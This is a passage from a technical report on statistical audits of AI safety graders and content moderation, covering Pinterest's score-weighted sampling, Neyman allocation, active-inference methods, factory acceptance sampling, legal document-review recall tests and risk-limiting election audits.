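An AI developer could publish the share of delivered outputs that broke its rules, with a 95% interval. In the running example, suppose the developer blocks the 1,000 flagged outputs and audits a random 15,000 of the 999,000 it delivers. If reviewers find three failures, the published rate would be 0.02%, with an interval of 0.004% to 0.058%. A developer with much more traffic could narrow the interval to about 0.015–0.025% by auditing about 364,000 outputs a quarter, the scale of YouTube's audit.

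The developer could also publish recall, which YouTube and Meta cannot calculate by views, because a chatbot's answer usually has one reader and blocking it prevents about one view. With 800 failures caught and between 41 and 584 missed, recall is between 58% and 95%. Outputs that reach many people, such as code in a popular app, would still need to be weighted by exposure.

A proactive rate would be even more misleading for a chatbot than for a social network. Someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it is unlikely to report the answer, so the developer's own systems will have found almost every failure it knows about.

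The developer could avoid some of the objections to YouTube and Meta by labeling the same sample under both the old and the new rules whenever the rules change. It could also have reviewers label the same sample before and after new training, and publish the results of both comparisons. Finally, it could let outside experts relabel a random part of the sample, which Barnett did not do for YouTube.

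Meta's exclusion of private messages would be harder for a chatbot developer to copy. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so a developer that excluded them would audit very little of its product. To include them, it would have to let reviewers read what users wrote. A later section covers the legal limits on such reading and its effects on the reviewers.

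## Sampling by classifier score: Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, gives each post its own chance of selection, whereas YouTube sorts views into five groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes Pinterest's system, which has run daily for more than a year. For each policy, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day and estimates the share of that day's views that went to violating posts.

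### Draw weights and reweighting

Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score, which sets its draw weight:

draw weight = views × (risk score + floor)

The chance of choosing a post on any one draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts viewed that day. The floor is a small constant, set below the lowest observed score, so that every post has some chance of selection. New posts without a score are given the day's median score.

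Risky posts are heavily over-represented in such a sample, so Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its draw probability:

prevalence = sum of (views ÷ draw probability) for violating posts ÷ the same sum for all sampled posts

This is a Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator. Views are also part of the draw weight, so they cancel out, and each post has a correction weight of 1 ÷ (risk score + floor).

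Suppose a sample contains 40 posts with a score of 0.8, ten of them violating, and 60 posts with a score of 0.02, one of them violating. If the floor is negligible, the correction weights are 1.25 and 50:

prevalence = (10 × 1.25 + 1 × 50) ÷ (40 × 1.25 + 60 × 50) = 62.5 ÷ 3,050 = 2.0%

The unweighted share of violating posts is 11%. A single low-scoring post supplies 80% of the weighted total of violations.

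The variance depends on how far each label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) is from the estimated prevalence:

variance ≈ sum of [correction weight² × (label − prevalence)²] ÷ (sum of correction weights)²

In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the sample had not included the one low-scoring violation, the estimate would have been 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.14 points. The interval would have been less than a tenth as wide and would have excluded the estimate of 2.0%. Yet by the rule of three, finding no violations in 60 low-scoring posts is consistent with a violation rate as high as 5% among such posts. Pinterest also computes intervals by bootstrapping, but that does not help here, for the reason given in the section on medical screening.

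Pinterest monitors how uneven the correction weights are with Kish's effective sample size, an estimate of how many equally weighted labels would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of correction weights)² ÷ sum of squared correction weights

In the example it is 62 for a sample of 100 labels. The formula does not use the values of the labels, so the result is the same whether or not the sample contains the low-scoring violation.

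### What the simulation showed

Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential and tested the method's efficiency in a simulation. The simulated population had 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and a few posts received far more views than the rest. The researchers drew 500 samples of 10,000 posts each, raising the risk score to different powers. A power of 0 ignores the score, a power of 1 is what Pinterest uses, and higher powers favour risky posts more strongly.

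| Power of the risk score | Effective sample size, as a share of labels | Width of the 95% interval, relative to a power of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.90 |

Using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Getting the same reduction without it would have taken 3.4 times as many labels. Violations made up 20% of the sample at a power of 4, compared with 1.9% at a power of 1. But the interval was almost three times as wide at the higher power, because a few posts with very large correction weights dominated each estimate.

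Effective sample size can reveal extreme weights, but it is a poor guide to precision when violations are rare. It fell by more than half as the power rose from 0 to 1, while the interval became much narrower. The researchers also tested a badly outdated score, which separated violating from harmless posts less well. The estimates remained unbiased, but the interval widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations, even though the effective sample size rose slightly. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in the sample.

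The simulation probably contained no violating posts that the classifier had scored as clearly safe. More than half of the harmless posts scored below 0.2, but under the assumed distribution only about one in 6,000 violating posts would score that low, and the population had only about 1,500 of them. Even in the test of the outdated score, only about 8% of violating posts scored below 0.2, and the share may be higher with real classifiers.

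In production, sampling by score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times higher, depending on the policy. Pinterest does not report how much its intervals narrowed. The result for a power of 4 shows that a sample with more violations can still give a worse estimate.

### A language model as the reviewer

A language model labels the sampled posts, following a policy description that experts have reviewed. Before launching a metric, Pinterest checks that the prevalence calculated from the model's labels is close to the prevalence calculated from the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people relabel a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on posts labeled by experts. Pinterest estimates that labeling with the model costs about 95% less than human labeling.

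Models differ widely as reviewers. On one policy, their recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single trained reviewer's, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 4 points above it, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect of switching models could therefore be mistaken for a change on the platform.

As with human reviewers, false positives cause the largest errors when violations are rare. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the model wrongly marks one harmless view in 1,000 as violating. If it catches 90% of violations, the measured prevalence is 0.19%. If it catches only half, the measured prevalence is 0.15%, which is closer to the truth because the missed violations offset some of the false positives. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false positives can inflate it by any multiple if violations are rare enough. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false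 positives.

It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's results and people's approaches the smallest change the metric can reliably detect. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the first threshold is a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Showing that the model's rate is below this would require it to label about 30,000 harmless posts without a mistake.

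On one policy's expert-labeled test set, a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human's, so the human's rate was at least 2.7%. At that rate, if 0.1% of views were violating, nearly all reported violations would be false. The test set probably contains many borderline posts, and errors should be much less common on ordinary posts, but Pinterest does not publish the false-positive rate for those.

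### Dividing 10,000 audits of unflagged outputs

An AI developer can sample unflagged outputs in the same way, using the grader's score but not view counts, since most answers have one reader. In the running example, suppose 9,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 missed failures. The other 990,000 scored low and contain the remaining 50. The developer can audit 10,000 outputs.

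When failures are rare, the variance of the estimated number missed is approximately:

variance ≈ sum over groups of (outputs in group × missed failures in group ÷ audits in group)

For a simple random sample, this is 999,000 × 200 ÷ 10,000, which gives a standard error of 141 missed failures. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of audits in each group proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. For rare failures, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure rate:

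- near the threshold: 9,000 × √(150 ÷ 9,000) ≈ 1,160
- low scores: 990,000 × √(50 ÷ 990,000) ≈ 7,040

About 86% of the audits therefore go to the low-score group, and the standard error falls to 82.

| Plan | Audits near the threshold | Audits of low scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 90 | 9,910 | 141 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,410 | 8,590 | 82 |
| In proportion to the chance of failure | 7,500 | 2,500 | 141 |
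| Everything near the threshold, plus 1,000 others | 9,000 | 1,000 | 222 |

Reading everything near the threshold leaves only 1,000 audits for the low-score group, so each failure found there counts as 990. This makes the standard error much larger than if the score were not used, even though most of the missed failures are near the threshold.

Even drawing outputs in proportion to their chance of failure gains nothing. An output near the threshold is 330 times as likely to be a failure as a low-scoring one, but under Neyman allocation it is only about 18 times as likely to be audited, 18 being roughly the square root of 330. A developer whose scores are accurate probabilities should therefore use their square roots. (Pinterest's simulated scores were not probabilities. Harmless posts averaged 0.2, although only 0.5% of all posts were violating.)

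Under Neyman allocation, the auditor would find about 23 failures near the threshold, each counting as 6.4 missed failures in the estimate. In the low-score group, the auditor would expect to find 0.43 failures, each counting as 115. The failures in this group, which the grader confidently scored as safe, are a quarter of the missed failures but account for 86% of the variance.

Neyman allocation requires a rough estimate of each group's failure rate, usually from a pilot audit. If the pilot finds no failures among 1,000 low-scoring outputs, using a rate of zero would assign every further audit to the near-threshold group. Farahat uses the rule of three in such cases, which here gives a rate of 0.3% and would assign about 98% of the next round to the low-score group. With 10,000 audits in that round, the standard error would be about 107. This is higher than the ideal 82 because the assumed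 rate is far too high, but still lower than a simple random sample's.

Farahat's job-posting audit included about 28,500 postings with no flag and no keyword suggesting remote work. Although this group appeared clean, he kept reading postings from it to lower the limit on how many could be remote. Before his second round, each posting he had read represented about 300 in the group, and he could say only that fewer than 3.3% were remote. After he had read 336 postings without finding a remote job, the limit fell to 0.9%, or about 250 postings.

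### When the low-score group has no finds

If the auditor reads everything near the threshold and 1,000 other outputs, there is a 95% chance that the 1,000 contain no failures. The estimate is then 150 missed failures with a calculated standard error of zero, because there is no sampling uncertainty near the threshold and the other 1,000 labels are all the same. The true number is 200, and the exact upper bound is about 3,100.

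Under Neyman allocation, the sample still has a 65% chance of containing no failures from the low-score group. If it contains none from that group and 23 from near the threshold, the estimate is about 147, with a calculated standard error of about 30. Adding one low-scoring failure would raise the estimate to about 262 and the standard error to about 119, so the audit appears most precise when it has found no low-scoring failures.

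Exact bounds avoid this problem, but they show that Neyman allocation helps less than its standard error suggests. With 23 finds near the threshold and none in the low-score group, the upper bound is about 645 missed failures if the auditor splits the 5% error allowance evenly between the groups. A simple random sample of the same size with two finds, the expected number, gives about 630. Most of the 645 comes from the low-score group, which could still contain about 425 missed failures after 8,590 audits with no finds. Using the score here improves the estimate but does not make it easier to certify a high recall.

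Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as a failure would report about nine false finds in the low-score group and one or two near the threshold. The false finds in the low-score group would add about 990 failures to the estimate, and those near the threshold would add about nine. The auditor should therefore have a second expert recheck the low-scoring finds first.

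Pinterest does something similar when prevalence rises unexpectedly, sending the violations that most influence the estimate to experts. But rechecking violations only after unexpected increases can lower the estimate and never raise it, which would bias the long-run trend downwards. Rechecking influential violations every day would treat rises and falls the same way.

### Uninformative scores and the floor

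A score that predicts the failures a grader catches may be no help in finding the ones the grader misses. Suppose the near-threshold group contained only its proportional share of the 200 missed failures, about two, and the low-score group contained the other 198. The table compares the plans, including one that makes half its draws uniformly and half in proportion to the supposed chance of failure.

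| Plan | Standard error if 150 misses are near the threshold | If only two are |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 141 | 141 |
| Neyman allocation | 82 | 151 |
| Half uniform, half in proportion to the chance of failure | 91 | 178 |
| In proportion to the chance of failure | 141 | 280 |
| Everything near the threshold, plus 1,000 others | 222 | 443 |

All the plans remain unbiased because the auditor knows the draw probabilities. Neyman allocation loses little because it already put most of the audits in the low-score group. The last plan is dangerous because its error would be hard to notice. The auditor would find two failures near the threshold and have an 82% chance of finding none among the other 1,000 outputs. In that case, the estimate would be two missed failures, again with a calculated standard error of zero.

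A very small floor keeps the estimate unbiased but barely improves its precision. Pinterest's simulation used a floor of one in a million. Suppose the near-threshold outputs scored 0.5 and all the others scored zero. If the auditor used that floor and drew 10,000 outputs in proportion to score, only about two would be expected to come from the low-score group, and each would represent about 450,000 outputs. If that group contained 50 missed failures, the estimate of that number would have a standard error of about 4,700.

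If half of the draws are uniform and the rest follow the classifier score, every output has at least half the chance of selection it would have in a simple random sample of the same size, so no failure found can get more than twice the weight it would have there. The standard error is therefore at most 41% higher, however bad the score is.

### Methods that choose the audits automatically

Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to set draw probabilities from a model's own uncertainty, and some update them as labels arrive. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, draw each item with a probability proportional to:

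√[(1 − 2*R*) × *u* + *R*²]

Here *u* is the model's estimate of the chance that it is wrong about the item, and *R* is the average of *u* over all items. For rare errors this is close to the square-root rule above, and the *R*² term acts as a floor. In an evaluation of a spam filter, 70 labels chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 chosen at random. But random sampling was better for a naive Bayes classifier, which made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence, so the method rarely selected them.

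In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid that problem by predicting a model's mistakes with a second model, which they could retrain after each label. They also gave every item a minimum probability of being drawn. Their method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. When they relied on the tested model's own uncertainty, the results for one image classifier were worse than with random sampling. A random forest, which is a quite different kind of model and needs less computation, gave the best results for that classifier because it made different mistakes. A developer could score unflagged outputs with a model unrelated to the grader, since the grader's score is least helpful for finding failures it confidently missed.

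*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this kind of selection with prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, the method used over 80% fewer labels than a random sample analyzed without a model. Part of that saving came from the model's predictions. An audit of unflagged outputs would not get that part from the grader's labels, because the grader labeled all of these outputs harmless. For yes-or-no labels, the method's standard measure of uncertainty is proportional to the chance of error. Sampling in proportion to that measure gains nothing when failures are rare and the probabilities are accurate. The method mixes this sampling with uniform draws, half and half by default when labels arrive one at a time. In the running example, that mixture lowers the standard error from 141 to 91.

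Later work has focused on what happens when the uncertainty estimates are bad. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval from survey data, using a model trained on very few responses. Active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling because it gave some people extreme probabilities of being drawn. Their method estimates the size of the model's errors and chooses the mixture of active and uniform sampling with the lowest expected variance. In large samples, this is at least as good as uniform sampling if the error estimates are sound. A safeguard moves the mixture towards uniform sampling when those estimates may be wrong.

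Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also describe active inference as brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and learn a smoother rule for assigning draw probabilities. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, chooses each new item from all the unlabeled items instead of considering them in a fixed order. This was more efficient than the fixed-order method in the vast majority of tests on eight datasets, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes made the estimates less precise.

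The savings may not carry over to very rare failures. The models that Sawade and colleagues tested were wrong on 2% to 3% of items, so even a random sample of 200 contained several errors. At the running example's elusion rate of 0.02%, a random sample of 200 would contain a failure about 4% of the time. An adaptive method would almost always have too few failures to correct a misleading score, and those it found would mostly be the kind the score already predicted.

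## Factory acceptance sampling applied to batches of AI outputs

Sometimes a developer needs a decision more than an estimate, such as whether to release a batch of outputs or review it again. Factories have made such decisions from samples since the 1920s, using rules that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

### Accepting or rejecting a lot

A lot is a group of items made under the same conditions and inspected together. Under the rule in Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), an inspector checks *n* items drawn at random and accepts the lot if at most *c* are defective. Otherwise, the inspector checks the rest of the lot. In their example, a buyer of 1,000-piece lots wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 5% defective pieces. The inspector checks 130 pieces and accepts the lot if at most three are defective.

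The rule gives a decision but no estimate of the defect rate. The plan's designer has to choose two defect rates and the risk of a wrong decision at each.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limiting quality (lot tolerance) | the defect rate at which the buyer wants lots rejected |
| Consumer's risk | the chance of accepting a lot at the limiting quality |
| Acceptable quality level (AQL) | the defect rate at which the producer wants lots accepted |
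| Producer's risk | the chance of rejecting a lot at the AQL |

NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives 1% to 20% as typical values for both the producer's and the consumer's risk. Dodge and Romig defined the producer's risk slightly differently, as the chance of rejecting a batch of the factory's usual quality.

In an audit of a grader, the lot is the pool of unflagged outputs and the defects are the missed failures. In the running example, suppose the developer wants to reject the lot if the grader missed 200 or more failures, which would put its recall at 80% or lower. The test from an earlier section, 15,000 audits with no finds allowed, has a consumer's risk of about 5%. The developer could get the same consumer's risk by allowing up to two finds in a sample of about 31,500.

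An operating-characteristic (OC) curve shows a plan's chance of accepting a lot at each defect rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans.

| Missed failures | Recall | 15,000 audits, no finds allowed | 31,500 audits, two allowed | 52,500 audits, five allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 25 | 97% | 69% | 96% | over 99% |
| 50 | 94% | 47% | 79% | 95% |
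| 100 | 89% | 22% | 39% | 57% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans are equally strict at the limit, but the first rejects many good lots. A grader that missed only 50 failures would fail it more than half the time, and a grader could miss at most three failures to have a 95% chance of passing.

Dodge and Romig chose *n* and *c* by counting both the sample and the extra work that rejected lots require. If reviewers read every rejected lot in full, a lot with 50 missed failures takes an average of about 537,000 reviews under the first plan, 234,000 under the second and 96,000 under the third. A fourth plan, which allows seven finds in 65,700 audits, lowers the average to about 80,000, close to the minimum. The plan with the smallest sample therefore requires the most reviews on average.

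Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, objected to fixing the risks of rejecting a good lot and accepting a bad one regardless of lot size. Wrongly rejecting a lot of ten million outputs would waste about ten times as many reviews as wrongly rejecting one of one million, but a larger sample would take the same number of reviews for either lot. The developer should therefore use a larger sample for the larger lot, so that the plan rejects fewer good lots.

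### A second sample when the first is inconclusive

In factory inspection, "double sampling" means inspecting a second sample in the same way as the first when the first does not settle whether to accept the batch. This is different from two-phase sampling. Dodge and Romig (1941) published ready-made plans of this kind for double sampling in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*.

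In the running example, the developer could audit 20,000 unflagged outputs, accept the lot if it finds no failures and reject it if it finds three or more. If it finds one or two, it would audit another 12,500 and accept the lot if the total was still no more than two. This plan accepts lots with 50 or 200 missed failures about as often as the single sample of 31,500 does. It takes about 27,000 audits on average when there are 50 missed failures, and about 22,000 when there are ten.

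Dodge and Romig found savings of 10% to 50% over the most useful part of their tables, although interrupting work to fetch a second sample could cancel them out. They also noticed that people liked double sampling because it seemed to give a batch a second chance. The guarantee still holds with this second chance because the designer fixes both sample sizes and all the limits in advance and counts both routes to acceptance in the consumer's risk.

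### Rectifying a rejected batch

Statisticians call this system rectifying inspection, because inspectors correct or replace every defective item they find. It limits the average number of defects that remain across many lots. Good lots contain few defects, while most bad lots fail the sample and full inspection then removes all their defects. The average is highest for lots of intermediate quality, and Dodge and Romig called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). For lots of 1,000, a sample of 145 with one defect allowed keeps the average at or below an AOQL of 0.50%, however bad the incoming lots are.

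In the running example, the plan with 31,500 audits has an AOQL of about 42 missed failures per batch, which occurs when the grader misses an average of about 72. If the grader missed an average of 200, only about ten would remain, because reviewers would read 95% of the batches in full.

Reading the other 967,500 outputs in a rejected batch would take about 32,000 hours at two minutes each. The developer would also have to hold the batch back until the reviewers finished. That may be possible for product descriptions or synthetic training data, but a chatbot's users have usually read its answers long before an audit. The developer could then warn those users or fix the grader for later batches, but could not replace the outputs.

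A less laborious response is to lower the grader's threshold and review only the outputs it newly flags. This may remove many of the missed failures, but the AOQL no longer applies, because it depends on full inspection finding every defect. Even a full review would not find every defect if the reviewers make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of missed failures, a batch that began with 1,000 would still contain 200 after a full review. More would remain in worse batches, so there would be no upper limit on the average.

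### Switching between normal and tightened inspection

The US military turned lot sampling into a standard, MIL-STD-105, which it cancelled in 1995. Quality Magazine reports that the cancellation notice refers buyers to ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 as one of two replacements. The international counterpart is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Both Z1.4 and ISO 2859-1 are for a continuing series of lots and adjust the inspection to the results of recent lots.

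According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, two rejections in five consecutive lots lead to tightened inspection, and five acceptances in a row restore normal inspection. Ten acceptances in a row allow reduced inspection. Under ISO 2859-1, a running score determines when reduced inspection is allowed, and sampling stops when five lots fail under tightened inspection. The standard's 2026 edition also allows an inspector to skip randomly chosen lots from a producer with a consistently good record.

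These rules combine evidence from several lots. Under the plan with 31,500 audits, the chance of at least two rejections in the first five batches depends on how many failures the grader misses in each:

| Missed failures per batch | Chance of a switch to tightened inspection |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 200 | almost 100% |

A tightened plan might keep the 31,500 audits but allow only one missed failure in the sample instead of two. A batch with 200 missed failures in total would then pass about 1% of the time, and one with 50 about 53% of the time.

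According to ISO, the scheme is meant to use the economic and psychological pressure of rejection to make producers keep their average quality at or above the AQL. The AQL therefore does not limit the defect rate in any one lot. For a lot that stands alone, such as a batch audited once before a product launch, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) provides plans based on limiting quality instead.

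### Acceptance tests for document review

Researchers have adapted these methods to legal document review done with classification software. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* describes a test with up to five stages. Reviewers read random documents from the whole collection until they have found 25 relevant ones, then check how many of those the producing party had handed over. If the number is neither high enough to accept the production nor low enough to reject it, they keep reading until they have found 50, and so on.

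| Relevant documents found so far | Reject if the party produced at most | Accept if it produced at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 24 |
| 50 | 32 | 43 |
| 100 | 69 | 82 |
| 200 | 145 | 156 |
| 400 | 300 | 301 |

Dimm's test has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a production with recall below 70%, and at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting one with recall above 80%. Reviewers have to read about 1 ÷ ρ documents to find each relevant one, where ρ is the prevalence of relevant documents. An ordinary recall estimate requires reading about 400 ÷ ρ documents, while Dimm's test typically requires 100 ÷ ρ to 200 ÷ ρ, and as few as 25 ÷ ρ when recall is high.

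At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, the test would take about 183,000 reviews on average if recall were 80%, 50,000 at 90% and 34,000 at 95%. A developer who has already reviewed every flagged output, and so knows how many failures the grader caught, can do about as well with a fixed sample. With the same error rates, about 170,000 unflagged outputs would be enough to distinguish 70% recall from 80%.

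Dimm rejects the test that samples only unproduced documents and fails if any relevant document is found. It needs fewer reviews, about 12 ÷ ρ, but it is more likely to reject a production than accept it unless recall is above 94%. A single borderline document can also decide the result. Sampling the whole collection reduces that risk in the same way as the blended sample in *Broiler Chicken*.

The sample from Dimm's test cannot also be used to estimate recall. A production often passes at an early stage partly because the sample happened to contain many produced documents, so the estimate would be too high on average.

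*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) addresses the related problem of when to stop a review in which software keeps reordering the documents as people read them. Its main rule uses a random sample of relevant documents that experts have identified separately. The review stops once it has reached a set number of the documents in that sample. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

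| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must reach |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 129 | 111 |
| 457 | 380 |

The first row holds because, if the review has found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it found all 14 in the sample is less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

Small samples take little effort to collect, but they can make the review much longer, because the last few documents in the sample may be very hard to find. In one test on a collection of about 161,000 documents, the worst of 100 runs with a sample of 14 took about 152,000 reviews. A sample of 129 required the fewest reviews in the worst case.

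Lewis and colleagues note that their rules can also set a cut-off on a classifier's ranking, which an AI developer could use to choose a grader's threshold. The developer would audit random outputs until it found 30 true failures, which would take about 30,000 outputs at a base rate of 0.1%, and then lower the threshold until the grader flagged 28 of them. This would give 95% confidence that the grader's recall on that batch was at least 80%. But if the 28th-highest-scoring failure had a score near zero, the grader would have to flag almost everything.

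### Repeating a test until it passes

A 5% consumer's risk applies to one test. If a developer draws a new sample each time a batch fails, a batch with 200 missed failures has about a 14% chance of passing within three attempts and a 40% chance within ten.

Document reviewers often do something similar without meaning to cheat. They read until they seem to have found most of the relevant documents, then sample the rest. If the sample contains a relevant document, they use it to train the software further, resume reading and test again later. Recall does improve between tests, but each test is another chance to pass by luck while recall is still too low.

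Checking a running estimate causes the same bias even when reviewers draw only one sample. Lewis and colleagues consider a review that stops as soon as it has found half of the relevant documents in a random sample. If the sample contains ten relevant documents, the review stops when it finds the fifth. On average, the fifth of ten randomly placed documents lies 5/11 of the way through all the relevant ones, so average recall is about 45% instead of 50%.

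Factories allow a producer to resubmit a rejected lot. *MIL-DTL-642E*, a US military specification, lets the contractor do so after repairing the defects or removing the defective units. The lot then undergoes tightened inspection, and the contractor must disclose the earlier rejection. An AI developer could likewise rescreen a rejected batch with a better grader and audit a new sample.

The developer can keep the overall risk at 5% by limiting the number of attempts in advance and dividing the risk among them. With five attempts at 1% each, every attempt would need about 23,000 clean audits instead of 15,000. The next section, on election audits, covers methods that let an auditor check the results after every item.

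### Where AI outputs differ from factory lots

ISO says its sampling plans can cover maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. But some of the plans' assumptions fit AI outputs poorly.

ISO's acceptance sampling standard applies to one producer and one production process at a time, while a batch of AI outputs may mix several products, languages and model versions. The consumer's risk still holds for such a batch as a whole if the sample is random, but the batch could pass even if most of its missed failures came from one small product. If the developer split the running example into ten equal products and tested each separately, each test would need about 14,000 clean audits, or about 140,000 in all.

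Switching rules depend more heavily on a stable process, because they use past lots to decide how closely to inspect the next one. People who want harmful outputs look for prompts that the grader misses and can share the ones that work, whereas metal parts do not react to inspection. Ten good batches in a row would give a developer little evidence about a jailbreak that appeared the next day. If those batches had led to reduced inspection, the developer would be less likely to notice the change when it mattered most, and any skipped batch would go unaudited.

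The economic pressure is also weaker when the same company produces the outputs, runs the grader and audits the results. Dodge and Romig's method works within a single company, where one department can act as the consumer of another's parts. But it needs someone with the authority and a reason to reject a batch, and a developer eager to release a product may have neither.

Human judgments of AI outputs are also less consistent than measurements of a manufactured part. At the false-positive rate of one in 1,000 used in earlier examples, 31,500 audits would produce about 32 false finds, so almost every batch would fail unless a second expert rechecked the finds first.

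Factory tolerances are usually much looser than AI developers need. The military specification allows an AQL of 1% for major defects and 2.5% for minor ones, about as lenient as the legal benchmarks for elusion. The strictest lot tolerance in Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables is 0.5%, or about 5,000 missed failures in the running example, so the developer would have to calculate a stricter plan.

Dodge and Romig's tables group different kinds of defects only if they are about equally serious. A grader's misses might range from a rude answer to working instructions for a weapon, so a developer would need a separate limit for each level of severity. Strict limits for the worst failures require many audits. To reject a batch with ten or more severe missed failures at least 95% of the time, the developer would have to audit about 259,000 outputs and accept the batch only if none of them was a severe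 failure. Dodge and Romig cautioned that sampling may be unsuitable for vitally important characteristics when inspecting every item is feasible.

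## Risk-limiting election audits: Colorado and Georgia

A fixed sampling plan is valid only if the auditor follows it to the end. Election officials use audits that let them check the evidence as they go, stop early if it is strong, and examine more ballots if it is weak.

In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. With a risk limit of 5%, an audit of a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of ending in a full count that names the right winner. The share of passing results that are wrong also depends on how often machines name the wrong winner, so a 5% risk limit does not mean that 5% of passing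 results are wrong.

### From the dice to a decision

In an election audit, the machine count corresponds to the grader and the paper ballots to the gold standard. Officials finish the machine count before generating a random seed in public. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado's county clerks wrap up third risk-limiting audit* (2018) describes a 20-digit seed produced by 20 rolls of ten-sided dice. A computer program uses the seed to list the ballots to pull. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can check the list, and nobody could have predicted it while the machines were counting. In 2025, clerks finished counting on November 14 and the seed meeting took place on November 17, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025).

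If auditors cannot find a chosen ballot, they cannot simply draw another. *SOBA* (2011), an early design for a public audit, has them treat the missing ballot as a vote for the runner-up in every contest it should have contained, so that losing a ballot never helps the reported winner.

The simplest design is a ballot-polling audit, in which the auditors read the sampled ballots without comparing them to machine records. Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob by 55% to 45%. The evidence starts at 1. Each ballot for Alice multiplies it by 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. The auditors stop when the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05.

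If the race was a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1, like a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If Bob won, the bets on Alice are worse than fair and the chance is even lower. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that the risk is typically highest at an exact tie. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses Ville's inequality, the general form of this limit on the gambler's chances, to show that the risk limit holds however often the auditors look at the results.

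Auditors can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that this cannot increase the risk, because a full count is assumed to find the true winner.

### Why close races need more ballots

If Alice's true share is 55%, every 100 ballots multiply the evidence by about 1.65 on average, so it reaches 20 after about 600 ballots. If the margin shrinks from ten percentage points to one, each ballot changes the evidence by a tenth as much, and the surplus of ballots for Alice is also a tenth as large. The audit therefore needs about 100 times as many ballots. At a 5% risk limit, an audit needs about 6 ÷ *m*² ballots on average, where *m* is the margin as a fraction.

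A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. Auditors check paper ballots against the machines' record of each one. If Alice's reported win is wrong, the machines' errors must add up to at least her margin. One misread ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, when a vote for Bob is recorded as a vote for Alice, so at least a fraction *m* ÷ 2 of the ballots must have been misread. By the rule of three, about 6 ÷ *m* matching ballots are enough to rule that out.

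| Reported margin | Comparison audit, every ballot matches | Polling audit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 600 |
| 1% | 600 | 60,000 |
| 0.26% | 2,300 | 890,000 |

Practical comparison methods need slightly more ballots to tolerate a few errors. The number of voters hardly affects the sample size needed unless the sample is a large share of the ballots. According to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026), Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, examining a US Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. At that margin of about 12%, a comparison audit would need about 50 matching ballots and a polling audit about 420.

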